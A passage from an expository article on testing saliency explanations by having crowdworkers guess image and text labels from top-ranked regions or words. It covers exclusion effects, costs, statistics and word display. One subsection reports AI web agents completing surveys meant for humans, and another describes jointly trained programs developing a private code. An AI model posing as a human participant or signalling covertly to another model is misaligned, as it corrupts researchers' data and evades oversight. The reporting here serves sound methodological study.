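| People | 9.6 | 14.6 | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-V3 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 21 | 236 |
| VGG19 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 16 | 244 |

People needed fewer regions to recognise a photograph with the order from Inception-ResNet-V2 than with the order from other people, but they needed more with the orders from the other two networks. On difficult photographs, Inception-ResNet-V2's advantage over the human order was only 0.3 regions, and the paper's tests did not find it significant. The advantage was clearer on easy photographs, where nearly twice as many were recognisable within the first five regions as with the human order.

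The averages seem to cover only the photographs that people eventually recognised. People recognised the most photographs with the VGG19 order, and if the extra ones were hard, they would have raised its average and made it look slower by comparison. The AUC in the 2021 study avoids this problem because it includes failed trials.

Zhang and colleagues think that context made the networks' rankings more helpful to people than the human ones. In a photograph of women in kimonos, the workers had chosen the cloth, while the networks also ranked faces and hands highly. A viewer who sees a face above a patch of patterned cloth can tell that the cloth is clothing.

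Müller and colleagues doubt that the human order reflected what people use to recognise a photograph. People asked for the regions most relevant to a kimono will naturally click on all of the kimono first, but they may also rely on the faces when they recognise the photograph at a glance. In Müller and colleagues' own experiments, where the gaze and drawing fragments included plenty of context, people made fewer errors with the human fragments than with those from either saliency method. That supports their objection, although the two studies also differed in their photographs, networks and saliency methods. The gaze data also involved some deliberate choice, because people in the earlier experiment were told to look deliberately at the relevant areas.

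Zhang and colleagues concede much of this. They encouraged their workers to include context but did not tell them that someone else would have to guess the object, and they say that a different instruction might have produced a different order. An order chosen to help a guesser, like Boom's in Peekaboom, would be a fairer human benchmark for this test than gaze or a list of "important" regions. Gaze is a natural choice for learning which areas people attend to. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, built a benchmark of that kind from eye tracking and a crowdsourcing experiment because they considered labels assigned by hand too subjective.

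A short time limit could make people fail on a fragment they would recognize if they had longer to look. The Weizmann Institute's *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* page lists a 2020 follow-up by Benoni, Harari and Ullman, which reports that recognition of minimal images can keep developing over seconds of viewing. Müller's participants had no time limit but were told to answer quickly, and most answers came after about a second.

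Researchers can get a full curve without uncovering anything gradually by showing each mask size to different people and taking one answer from each person. This removes second guesses but requires many more viewings. With the 2021 study's seven masks and ten people for each, its 6,250 combinations of picture and ranking would need 437,500 separate viewings instead of 62,500 trials.

### Wrong labels and answering by exclusion

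Someone who can't tell that a dark square is part of a monitor may still be sure that it isn't part of a desert. If the only other choice is "office", they will answer correctly without recognising the monitor. Müller and colleagues call this working by exclusion, and they noticed it after Experiment 1. Four of the five possible wrong words in that experiment belonged to a different type of scene, so people could often reject them from overall colour and texture. When the researchers analysed the mismatching trials separately, they found very few errors and no difference between the kinds of fragment, so this half of the experiment contributed almost nothing to the comparison.

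Experiment 2 mostly prevented people from answering by exclusion, since the wrong word offered for an office was now always "dining room". Indoors, the gap between XRAI and Grad-CAM grew from 7.1 to 10.2 percentage points. On objects, Grad-CAM's error rate had been 2.7 points higher than XRAI's, which could have been chance, and was now 7.5 points higher. But the gap on landscapes shrank, and people made slightly fewer errors with XRAI on objects than before, which harder labels can't explain. Some of the change must come from the second experiment having new participants. The mismatching trials in Experiment 1 are therefore better evidence of exclusion than the comparison between the two experiments.

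Workers in the 2021 image study had more room for exclusion. With the random wrong labels that Lu and colleagues used, a patch of fur could be enough to rule out a fish and two birds, and after each mistake a worker could strike out the label that had just failed. Suppose the list has five labels and stays the same. A worker who recognises nothing and simply clicks on one label after another will hit the right one by the fifth mask at the latest, at an exposure rate of 30%. Averaged over the five possible positions of the right label, and counting people as correct from their first right answer onwards, this worker's AUC is

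$$\frac{0.975 + 0.925 + 0.875 + 0.825 + 0.75}{5} = 0.87,$$

which is higher than Grad-CAM's 0.752 for animals. Drawing new wrong labels after each mistake would not help. The correct label has to stay on the list, so a worker could look for the one that appears twice.

Most workers can't have done this, or the random baseline would have scored far above 0.35. But even a few such workers would bring the methods' scores closer together. The simplest remedy is to allow only one guess per picture. An experimenter who wants to keep gradual uncovering can record every wrong click and check whether the methods rank the same when only correct first guesses count.

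Harder wrong labels also help. Selvaraju and colleagues used about the hardest possible in their two-class test of Grad-CAM. Both answer options were objects in the photograph, so a hint of the setting didn't help workers choose between them. The test covered 90 pairs of a photograph and a category, with nine answers for each visualisation, or 810 answers per method. The best visualisations scored 61%. They might have scored far higher if the wrong answer had been an object outside the photograph, but they could have done so without separating the two objects in it.

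If the list contains very similar labels, such as "fox" and "coyote", some people will guess wrong because they don't know the difference, whatever pixels they see. Researchers can identify such pairs by showing the complete photographs and the same list to a separate group, then drop or replace the labels that group confuses.

The list of answers can also stay the same for every picture. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of how well people and networks recognise distorted photographs, the 19 participants always chose among the same 16 classes by clicking on an icon. Random guessing is right about 6% of the time with such a list, and no picture is made easier by a random draw of wrong answers. People can still rule out wrong answers when the classes differ a lot.

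When people type the label instead of choosing it from a list, they can't find it by eliminating the other options. Zhang and colleagues used this method and let workers make dozens of guesses per photograph. The researchers had to accept synonyms and small misspellings, and they could use only classes that everyone knows and calls by one name. They excluded "crane", for example, because it is both a bird and a machine. In a pilot study, workers still guessed without recognizing the image, by typing the labels of photographs they had already seen, so the researchers never showed a worker two photographs from the same class.

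## Recruiting people and estimating uncertainty

The scores in a label-guessing test vary slightly with which inputs the experimenter picks and who answers. The experimenter needs enough inputs and enough people to tell a real difference between saliency methods from this variation, and each extra judgement costs money.

### What ten judgements per picture cost

About 3,200 people took part in the 2021 image study. Lu and colleagues recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk and on Lancers, a Japanese platform, and paid 50 US cents or 40 yen for judging 20 combinations of picture and ranking. At the dollar rate, ten judgements for each of the 6,250 combinations would cost

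$$\frac{6{,}250 \times 10}{20} \times \$0.50 = \$1{,}562.50$$

before platform fees.

Lu and colleagues recalculated the AUCs from smaller samples to see whether they needed so many judgements. The smallest sample averaged 0.3 workers per combination, so most combinations had no judgement.

| Workers per combination | Food: Grad-CAM | Food: SmoothGrad | Food: vanilla gradient | Animals: Grad-CAM | Animals: SmoothGrad | Animals: vanilla gradient |
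|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.639 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.752 | 0.592 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.636 | 0.431 | 0.399 | 0.755 | 0.596 | 0.608 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0.745 | 0.603 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.450 | 0.419 | 0.752 | 0.591 | 0.616 |
| 0.3 | 0.647 | 0.474 | 0.422 | 0.742 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

Lu and colleagues' claim that the ranking does not change with the number of workers holds for food, but on animals SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient changed places in the smallest sample. Grad-CAM still ranked first in that sample, which would have cost only about $47. A small budget can therefore be enough to find a large difference, but not to determine the order of two methods that are 0.016 apart.

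The check is weaker than it looks because every sample came from the same answers about the same photographs. A sample with seven of the ten judgements will nearly always agree with the full set, and that agreement can't show whether the order would hold for new photographs.

### Why more people can't replace more pictures

Suppose $x_i$ is the share of all possible workers who would recognise picture $i$ from a given mask. The experimenter shows $n$ pictures to $K$ people each and averages the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for tests of language models that also works here, with a person's guess in place of a model's answer:

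$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is large when some pictures are much harder than others, and asking more people about each picture does not reduce it. The other term comes from people disagreeing about the same picture, and it shrinks as $K$ grows.

In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ equal to 1/12 and the disagreement term 1/6. For a total of 1,000 judgements, showing 100 pictures to ten people each gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.2 percentage points. Showing 200 pictures to five people each lowers it to 2.4 points, and showing 1,000 pictures to one person each lowers it to 1.6 points.

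The formula assumes that a different person gives every answer, but in practice each worker judges 20 or 100 inputs, and someone who is good at spotting animals raises the accuracy on all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when an analysis ignores which answers came from the same person. They used real datasets in which many people had rated the same texts, and compared two simulated models, one slightly worse than the other. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. In one dataset, where the same 123 people had rated all 350 conversations, the p-value with 5,000 judgements was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it took this into account.

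In another of their datasets, each group of people had rated a batch of 20 comments. When the analysis accounted for the batches, a significant difference in accuracy required 2,500 judgements instead of 500. This problem should be smaller in the 2021 image study, which drew its combinations at random.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed number of judgements on more items or on more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators rate machine translations, and they recommend one rating per item so that the budget covers as many items as possible. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results. The best split depends on whether the items or the people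 vary more. Pandita and colleagues found that many ratings per item helped most when the aim was to match the whole spread of opinion, such as on whether a comment is offensive. A label-guessing test has a true label and usually reports average accuracy, so the better default is to use more inputs with a few people judging each.

### The uncertainty of one score

Suppose people recognise 82 out of 100 texts from a method's top-ranked words. Miller's formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

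$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100}} = 0.038,$$

and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 percentage points, either way. It runs from 74.5% to 89.5%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with new texts, about 95% of the intervals calculated like this would contain the method's accuracy on all texts of that kind. Halving the width takes four times as many texts.

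This simple formula fails near 0% and 100%. If people recognise 20 out of 20 pictures, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

The 100 must be the number of separate texts. If people judge the same 100 texts at five lengths, there are 500 results, but a text that is hard at 10 words is probably also hard at 20. Treating the results as independent would make the interval too narrow. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

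### Comparing methods on the same inputs

When two methods rank the words of the same texts, a hard text tends to lower both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by looking at the difference on each text. In this invented example, people recognise 82 of 100 texts with method A and 74 with method B:

| | Recognised with B | Not recognised with B |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised with A** | 72 | 10 |
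| **Not recognised with A** | 2 | 16 |

If we knew only the two totals, we would have to treat them as coming from unrelated texts. The 95% interval for A's 8-point lead would then run from −3.4 to 19.4 points, so B might be better.

McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, uses only the 12 texts on which the methods had different results. The other 88 can't tell us which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each of the 12 would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

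$$p = 2 \times \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{2^{12}} = 0.039,$$

where 66, 12 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 10, 11 and 12 heads. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the pairing has turned an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence for A.

A bootstrap over inputs gives an interval for the size of the lead. The experimenter draws 100 texts at random, with replacement, from the original 100, keeping both methods' results for each text together. The experimenter then calculates A's lead in this sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the leads. Here it runs from roughly 2 to 15 points. The same procedure works for the AUC, which McNemar's test doesn't apply to. To include the variation between people, the experimenter can also resample the workers, keeping each worker's answers together.

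A study needs more inputs to detect a smaller difference. If the methods' results differ on 12% of texts, as in the example, a study needs about 145 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 8 points, and nearly 600 for a lead of 4 points.

Comparing many methods also produces false alarms. Seven saliency methods and a random baseline make 28 pairs, and a few are likely to look different by chance. Holm's correction, a standard remedy, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 28, or about 0.0018, and relaxes the threshold step by step for the others. The 0.039 in the example wouldn't pass if it were one of 28. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied this correction to a published ranking of nine language models. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance. An experimenter who only wants to know which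 methods beat the random baseline can choose those seven comparisons in advance and correct only for them.

### Knowledge, memory and fatigue

Cultural knowledge may explain part of the large variation between workers on food in the image study, but some of it must be luck. Each worker's average came from only 20 combinations, so a worker who happened to be shown many Grad-CAM masks would seem better at the task than one who was shown many random masks. The study combined a Japanese platform with Mechanical Turk, so its food scores probably also depend on the mix of workers. Reporting results by country, or asking workers afterwards which dishes they know, would show how much the mix matters.

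Riley and colleagues reduce the effect of rater differences by giving all translations of the same text to one person, so that a harsh rater is harsh on every system. A label-guessing test can't do this, because someone who has recognised a cat from Grad-CAM's mask will remember it when shown SmoothGrad's mask for the same picture. But each worker can see every method equally often, with a different picture each time, a design that Riley and colleagues also tested.

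In their text study, Lu and colleagues used 100 texts per dataset, each in 40 versions (eight rankings at five lengths). Each worker judged every text once, in only one of its versions. With 200 workers per dataset, each version of a text received five judgements.

A hundred tasks took about 18 minutes, or 11 seconds each, and people's attention can drift in 18 minutes. Putting the tasks in random order spreads the effects of fatigue over all the methods. Comparing accuracy on the first and last 20 tasks would show whether fatigue lowers accuracy and whether the batches should be shorter.

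### Pay and careless answers

For those 18 minutes, workers earned 330 yen, or about 1,100 yen an hour, slightly above the minimum wage in Japan. The image study paid much less per judgement. At $15 an hour, its 50 cents would pay for two minutes of work, or six seconds for each combination, including each time the program uncovers more pixels. If a combination takes 15 seconds on average, paying $15 an hour would raise the cost of the study from about $1,560 to about $3,900. Low pay is unfair to workers and encourages them to click through quickly.

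Lu and colleagues removed submissions that took less than two minutes or were obviously poor, such as those answering "I don't know" to all 100 tasks. This catches only extreme cases, since someone who clicks at random every three seconds takes five minutes and passes. Random answers are equally accurate on average for every method, so they shrink the differences between methods. If a fifth of all answers are random, a true lead of 10 percentage points becomes 8.

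The study also combined the five judgements by a vote, counting a text as recognised if the true label got more votes than any other answer, including "I don't know". One careless worker rarely changes the outcome, but the score describes groups of five instead of individuals. With two possible answers, a group is right 94% of the time if each person has an 80% chance of being right, and 68% of the time if each has a 60% chance. The vote therefore widens a 20-point difference between individuals to 26 points between groups, so researchers should publish the individual accuracies too.

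As a final check, members of the laboratory judged 100 randomly chosen tasks from each dataset. They agreed with the crowd on whether the label was recognisable in 86% of tasks for film reviews (IMDB) and 93% for news (AG News). The crowd recognised the label in about 62% of review tasks and 71% of news tasks, and two unrelated sets of answers with those success rates would agree by chance on 53% and 59%. The actual agreement was well above these levels, which suggests that most workers took the task seriously.

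### Workers who answer with language models

Workers can now give the task to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, of using a language model, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where part of the 2021 image study took place. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study without protection against bots that received an alarming number of answers apparently written by them.

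If workers paste the visible words into a chatbot, the test measures how well the chatbot guesses from them. Workers who use the same chatbot will also tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

It is unclear how common chatbot use would be in a label-guessing test. Xu and Malkin's survey included questions that required written answers, and they identified suspected chatbot users mainly by copying and pasting. Clicking on a label such as "cat" leaves no such trace, but it takes so little work that a chatbot saves hardly any effort.

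Removing fast workers doesn't solve the problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds reported seeing language-model use, and most of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But the workers Xu and Malkin suspected took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. A simple comprehension question worked better, with 67% of suspects answering correctly compared with 91% of the others. A label-guessing test can include similar checks, such as a fully visible cat, which everyone should recognise, and a blank picture, for which the honest answer is "I don't know".

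Asking people not to use AI is easy and may stop some automated programs. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three web-browsing AI agents to fill out the survey. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of 30 attempts, Claude's completed 17 and Gemini's completed none. When the survey began with a request not to use AI, Perplexity's agent completed seven and Claude's completed none.

Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest keeping tasks short and showing text as an image so that workers can't copy it, though workers can still give a chatbot a screenshot. Because any filter will remove some honest workers and miss some dishonest ones, they recommend reporting the exclusion rules and comparing the results with and without the excluded answers. If two saliency methods switch rank when the suspected workers are removed, the study doesn't show which is better.

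## Replacing ranked regions with ranked words

A label-guessing test on text follows the same steps as one on images. A saliency method ranks the words of a film review, the experimenter shows people the top k words, and they answer "positive", "negative" or "I don't know". But unlike pixels, words have meaning on their own, which affects how the experimenter has to score, select and display them.

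### From token scores to word scores

BERT, the language model that Lu and colleagues used in their text study, first splits a text into tokens. A common word is one token, while a rarer one such as "unwatchable" may become "un", "watch" and "able". The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In BERT-Base, the version they used, each embedding has 768 numbers.

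A gradient method computes a derivative for every one of these numbers, so each token has 768 derivatives, compared with three for a colour pixel. The experimenter has to reduce them to one score. One option is the length of the vector of derivatives, which is never negative. Another is to multiply each derivative by the number it belongs to and add up the products:

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{768} \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial e_{ij}}\, e_{ij},$$

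where $e_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of token $i$. The result is a rough estimate of how much the token adds to the score of category $c$. It can be negative, for instance for "boring" in a review that the classifier calls positive. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, ranked words by the absolute value, which can put "boring" near the top, where it would lead a reader to the wrong answer.

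The next step is to combine the scores of a word's tokens into one score. Suppose the three tokens of "unwatchable" score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the single token "plot" scores 0.5. Adding the scores gives "unwatchable" 0.8 and ranks it above "plot", but taking their average (0.27) or maximum (0.4) ranks it below. The rule can therefore affect which words people see. Adding suits Integrated Gradients, because its token scores sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the reference input. But if scores can't be negative, adding favours words that split into many tokens, and those words tend to be long and rare.

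Without this step, people may have to guess from fragments. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) ranks tokens by their average scores, and one of its lists includes "sy" and "wo". BERT also scores punctuation marks and some special tokens it adds to the text. Lu and colleagues left both out of what they showed people.

### What one word can give away

A single word can reveal a text's label, whereas a single pixel reveals almost nothing about a photograph. Someone who sees "goalkeeper" will label the news item as sports. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) lists the top words for several texts, and those for one film review include the reviewer's rating, "3/10". An experimenter could delete such ratings to make the test harder, but if the classifier relied on the rating, a ranking without it would misrepresent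 the classifier.

Single words can also mislead. Another of their examples is a news item about new police powers to prosecute people who test positive for drugs when arrested. The top words include "test", "positive" and "tougher", which could also come from a story about doping in sport. The classifier labelled the item "sports".

How much people can infer from a few words depends on the task. Treviso and Martins trained a simple program to recover a classifier's label from ten words of each text. With randomly chosen words, it succeeded for 92% of news items, which had four possible topics, but only 67% of film reviews, which had two possible labels. With the words to which the classifier gave the most attention, it succeeded for 98% of news items and 93% of reviews. Choosing words by attention therefore improved the result on news by only six points. People may need more words than a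 trained program does, but experimenters who use news items should expect random words to be a strong baseline.

Part of the difference comes from text length. Film reviews in the IMDB collection, which nearly all these studies used, average 231 words, so ten words are about 4% of a review. The item about drug tests has 40 words, so ten words are a quarter of it. Because the same number of words can give very different exposure rates, experimenters should report text length as well as k.

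A text can also contain words that support different labels. Vo and colleagues' method, AIM, ranks the words separately for each label. For an enthusiastic review of a short film, its ranking for "positive" includes "perfect", "brilliant" and "beautiful", while its ranking for "negative" includes "stupidity" and "banality", which the reviewer used about the surrounding culture. People would probably guess opposite labels from these two lists.

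### Showing the same five words in three ways

Take this invented review, which is negative: "The trailer looked great, but the film is not funny and I nearly fell asleep." Suppose a saliency method ranks "trailer", "great", "film", "not" and "funny" highest. An experimenter could display them in any of these ways:

| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Bare list | film, funny, great, not, trailer |
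| Adjacency kept | film, great, not funny, trailer |
| Dots for hidden words | . trailer . great . . film . not funny . . . . . |

From the bare list, a reader might form "a great, funny film, not like the trailer" and answer "positive". The words fit "Great trailer, but the film is not funny" equally well. Keeping "not funny" together rules out the first reading, but the film could still be great without being meant to be funny. The dots show that "great" comes soon after "trailer" and that two words separate "great" from "film". The most natural reading is now that the trailer was great and the film was not, though the reader can't be sure.

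Keeping the original order without marking the gaps would be worse than shuffling the words. It gives "trailer great film not funny", which contains "great film", a phrase the reviewer never wrote. Lu and colleagues used dots in their text study partly to prevent such false phrases.

Dots also show people the length of the text and the position of each visible word, which the saliency method did not select. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with BERT, which also receives the positions. The random baseline provides the same information if the experimenter displays it in the same way. For a classifier that ignores word order, a shuffled list would be closer to the information the classifier uses.

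Changing the display can't restore a word that the ranking missed. If "not" had come sixth in the example, people would see ". trailer . great . . film . . funny" followed by more dots, and many would answer "positive". Deleting stopwords (very common words, such as "the" and "of", that carry little meaning on their own) can cause the same problem, because some standard stopword lists include "not".

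### Earlier tests with selected words

Researchers had asked people to guess a text's label from selected words before Lu and colleagues adapted their image test to text. Chen, Song and colleagues did this in *Learning to Explain* (2018) to test L2X, their method for selecting important words. Treviso and Martins later ran their own tests, as did Vo and colleagues. All three groups used IMDB film reviews, but their tests differed in most other respects.

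| | L2X test (2018) | Explanation Game (2020) | AIM test (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Convolutional network, 90% accurate | Recurrent network, 92% accurate | Recurrent network, 85% accurate |
| Reviews | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| People | Mechanical Turk workers | Two annotators | 30 university students |
| Words per review | 10 | 5 for the standard methods | 10 |
| Display | Adjacency kept | Shuffled word cloud | Bare list |
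| Correct answer | Classifier's label | Classifier's label | True label |

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. None of these tests evaluated explanations of BERT or a later language model.

L2X trains a separate network to pick the words that carry the most information about the classifier's label. The quantity it tries to maximise is the mutual information between the selected words $X_S$ and the label $Y$:

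$$I(X_S; Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid X_S)}{P(Y)}\right].$$

If the words give no information about the label, $P(Y \mid X_S)$ equals $P(Y)$ and the mutual information is zero. If the two labels are equally common and the words make the label certain, the mutual information reaches its maximum of $\log 2$. L2X's aim is close to that of a guessing test, since both depend on whether someone could work out the label from the words. L2X should therefore do better on such a test than a method that only measures how sensitive the classifier is to each word.

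Workers' answers matched the classifier's label for 84.4% of the reviews. The classifier, given only the same ten words, repeated its original label for 90.8%. In a second experiment, with another classifier, people saw one selected sentence per review instead of ten words and matched the label for 77.4%. Sentences in these reviews average about 22 words, so people did worse with roughly twice as many words, even though those words formed a grammatical sentence. Ten words from anywhere in a review may cover several of the reviewer's opinions, while a single sentence may contain none. The change of classifier could also explain some of the difference.

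Chen and colleagues mixed in word lists from other methods, but they report people's score only for L2X. Without a score for another method or a random baseline, it is hard to tell how good 84.4% is. They point out that it is slightly higher than the 83.3% from an earlier study in which people read the original reviews. This doesn't mean that ten words are as informative as a whole review, because the 84.4% leaves out every review that people judged "neutral" from the ten words, which are the cases where those words failed to convey an opinion.

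The AIM test provides the missing comparison, since the students judged word lists from AIM, L2X and LIME. Vo and colleagues also excluded "neutral" answers from the accuracy, but they report how common these were. The table adds an estimate of the accuracy with "neutral" counted as a failure. For example, 91.59% of answers for AIM were not neutral, and 90.1% of those were right, so about 82.5% of all answers were right. The last column is the share of stopwords and punctuation among each method's ten words, measured on IMDB reviews.

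| Method | Accuracy without "neutral" | "Neutral" answers | Correct out of all answers (estimate) | Stopwords and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.10% | 8.41% | 82.5% | 8.22% |
| L2X | 83.03% | 12.22% | 72.9% | 12.89% |
| LIME | 84.13% | 19.22% | 68.0% | 36.55% |

LIME is slightly ahead of L2X if neutral answers are left out and about five points behind if they count as failures. Leaving them out benefits a method whose lists are often uninformative. LIME's lists were uninformative most often, probably because more than a third of their words were stopwords or punctuation. LIME also lists each word only once, while AIM can select the same word several times. One of AIM's lists contains "great" three times, which uses up two extra places but also shows how emphatic the review is.

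AIM's lead is less certain than it might seem with 30 students judging the lists, because the lists came from only 50 reviews. Its seven-point lead over L2X amounts to three or four reviews. The students worked through one section per method. Vo and colleagues randomised the reviews within each section but don't mention varying the order of the sections, so practice or fatigue may have affected some methods more than others. They also included only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

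### The explainer and the layperson

Treviso and Martins describe explanation as communication between an explainer and a layperson, which makes their test the closest of the three to Peekaboom. The explainer receives the text $x$ and the classifier's label $C(x)$ and sends a few words from the text. The layperson $L$ sees only these words and guesses the classifier's label. Their score, the communication success rate, is the share of texts for which the guess matches:

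$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[L(E(x_n, C(x_n))) = C(x_n)\big].$$

$E(x_n, C(x_n))$ stands for the words the explainer sends about text $n$. The expression after the sum is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. The layperson can be a person or a program. Treviso and Martins mostly used a simple program, because a powerful one might guess the label even from badly chosen words.

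They also gave both kinds of layperson a second task, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The layperson saw the second sentence in full but only a few words from the first, four for the standard methods. Four of the explainers worked with the same classifier, so their scores are comparable:

| Words chosen by | Reviews: people | Reviews: program | Sentence pairs: people | Sentence pairs: program |
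|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 89.25% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Erasure | 89.25% | 94.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Gradient times embedding | 73.5% | 84.5% | 65.75% | 72.5% |
| Joint training | 96.75% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |

Erasure selects the word with the most attention, blanks it out, runs the classifier again, and repeats this until it has selected enough words. On film reviews, people's accuracy was nearly 16 percentage points lower with the gradient method than with attention or erasure. That is about 63 of the 400 answers that two people gave on 200 reviews, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

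Treviso and Martins jointly trained the explainer and the program that plays the layperson, rewarding both when the latter recovered the classifier's label. The two programs could develop a private code. For example, the explainer could send a character's name whenever the label is "positive" and a verb whenever it is "negative". To prevent this, the researchers banned stopwords from the messages, hid the classifier's label from the explainer during part of the training, and rewarded the explainer for reproducing the classifier's internal state.

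On film reviews, people matched the label for 96.75% of reviews from fewer than three words on average. On sentence pairs, the program matched 93.5% of labels but people matched only 58%, fewer than with any other explainer in the table. The program may have learned to read signals that mean nothing to a person. A test with people can reveal this problem, but it can't reveal whether an explainer picks "excellent" whenever the classifier's label is "positive", regardless of whether the classifier relied on that word.

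Sentence pairs are also harder to judge from isolated words. From "dog", "man" and "chases", nobody can tell who is chasing whom, and the second sentence may depend on it. But people could see the whole second sentence, and the program could match about 74% of the labels from that sentence alone. People may therefore have scored 72% with little help from the selected words. Showing people random words as a baseline would have measured how much the selected words helped.

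### How people read highlighted words

Saliency maps for text usually show the complete text with the important words in colour. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied whether people read the colours as intended. They showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 sentences from English reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so a word's length or meaning could not systematically affect how strongly it was coloured. If workers rated some kinds of word as more important than others at the same strength of colour, the difference would therefore come from the workers.

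The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but other factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have larger coloured boxes, which may explain the rise. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ones, apparently because people partly rated how important the word would have been to themselves. Ratings also rose gradually during the experiment.

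The researchers repeated the study in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task, and again in English with scores from Integrated Gradients instead of random colours. Word length had an effect in all three studies, but most of the other effects appeared in only one or two. When the researchers showed the scores as bars above the words, the effect of word length disappeared, which supports the idea that the coloured area had caused it.

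Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then studied how neighbouring words affect how important a word seems. They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and analysed answers from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw scores from SHAP. In the experiment with random colours, a word seemed less important next to an unrelated word with a stronger colour. It seemed more important if the stronger word came just before it and the two formed a phrase. For instance, a strongly coloured "New" could have this effect on a moderately coloured "York" in "New York".

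With the SHAP scores, neighbours within a phrase again affected the ratings, but this time the effect came from the word on the right. The experiments are therefore better evidence that neighbouring words affect ratings than that the effect comes from a particular side. Jacovi and colleagues claim only to have shown that such effects exist in a common setting.

Both papers studied highlighted words in complete texts, and people rated importance instead of guessing a label, so applying the results to a label-guessing test is an inference. The effect of word length may not carry over at all, since isolated words have no coloured boxes. The effect of emotional words seems more likely to, because someone who sees "awful" among nine neutral words will probably base the answer on it. Neighbours may matter even more in a guessing test, since the reader can't check a false impression such as "great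 film" against the full sentence. An experimenter could test this by showing the same top-ranked words to one group as a bare list and to another with dots, and comparing how often each group names the label.

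## Running the test on text

Lu and colleagues published their text study in May 2024. They added one layer to BERT-Base, a model from 2018, and trained two separate classifiers. One labelled film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative, and the other sorted short news items from AG News into "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Science".

### The texts and the tasks

The researchers picked 100 texts at random for each task: 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and 25 news items from each category. The classifier had labelled all of them correctly. A separate experiment used misclassified texts.

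The test used rankings from seven saliency methods and a random baseline. Six of the methods have already come up: attention averaged over all layers, attention from the last layer alone, vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Input×Grad, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding and was also tested by Treviso and Martins. The seventh, DeepLIFT, compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a reference input, and traces the difference in output back to the tokens layer by layer.

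Most of the methods picked largely different words. When Lu and colleagues compared each method's top 40 words for 100 film reviews, most pairs of methods shared between 28% and 58% of their words. The exception was Input×Grad and DeepLIFT, which shared 87%.

Workers saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original positions, with dots replacing the hidden words, and chose a label or "I don't know". The instructions showed an example headline about an Israeli attack in Gaza, with only "Attack", "Kills" and "Says" visible. "Attack" and "Kills" suggest a conflict, so a worker could reasonably answer "World".

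The texts were in English, but the workers came from the Japanese platform Lancers and read the instructions in Japanese. They needed intermediate English and could look up words on a translation website. Lu and colleagues say the answers were still better than those they got from Mechanical Turk. Reading in a foreign language affects every ranking, but it may put a method that selects rare or idiomatic words at a disadvantage.

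Five workers judged each version of a text, and the text counted as recognised only if the true label won their vote outright.

### How the score is calculated

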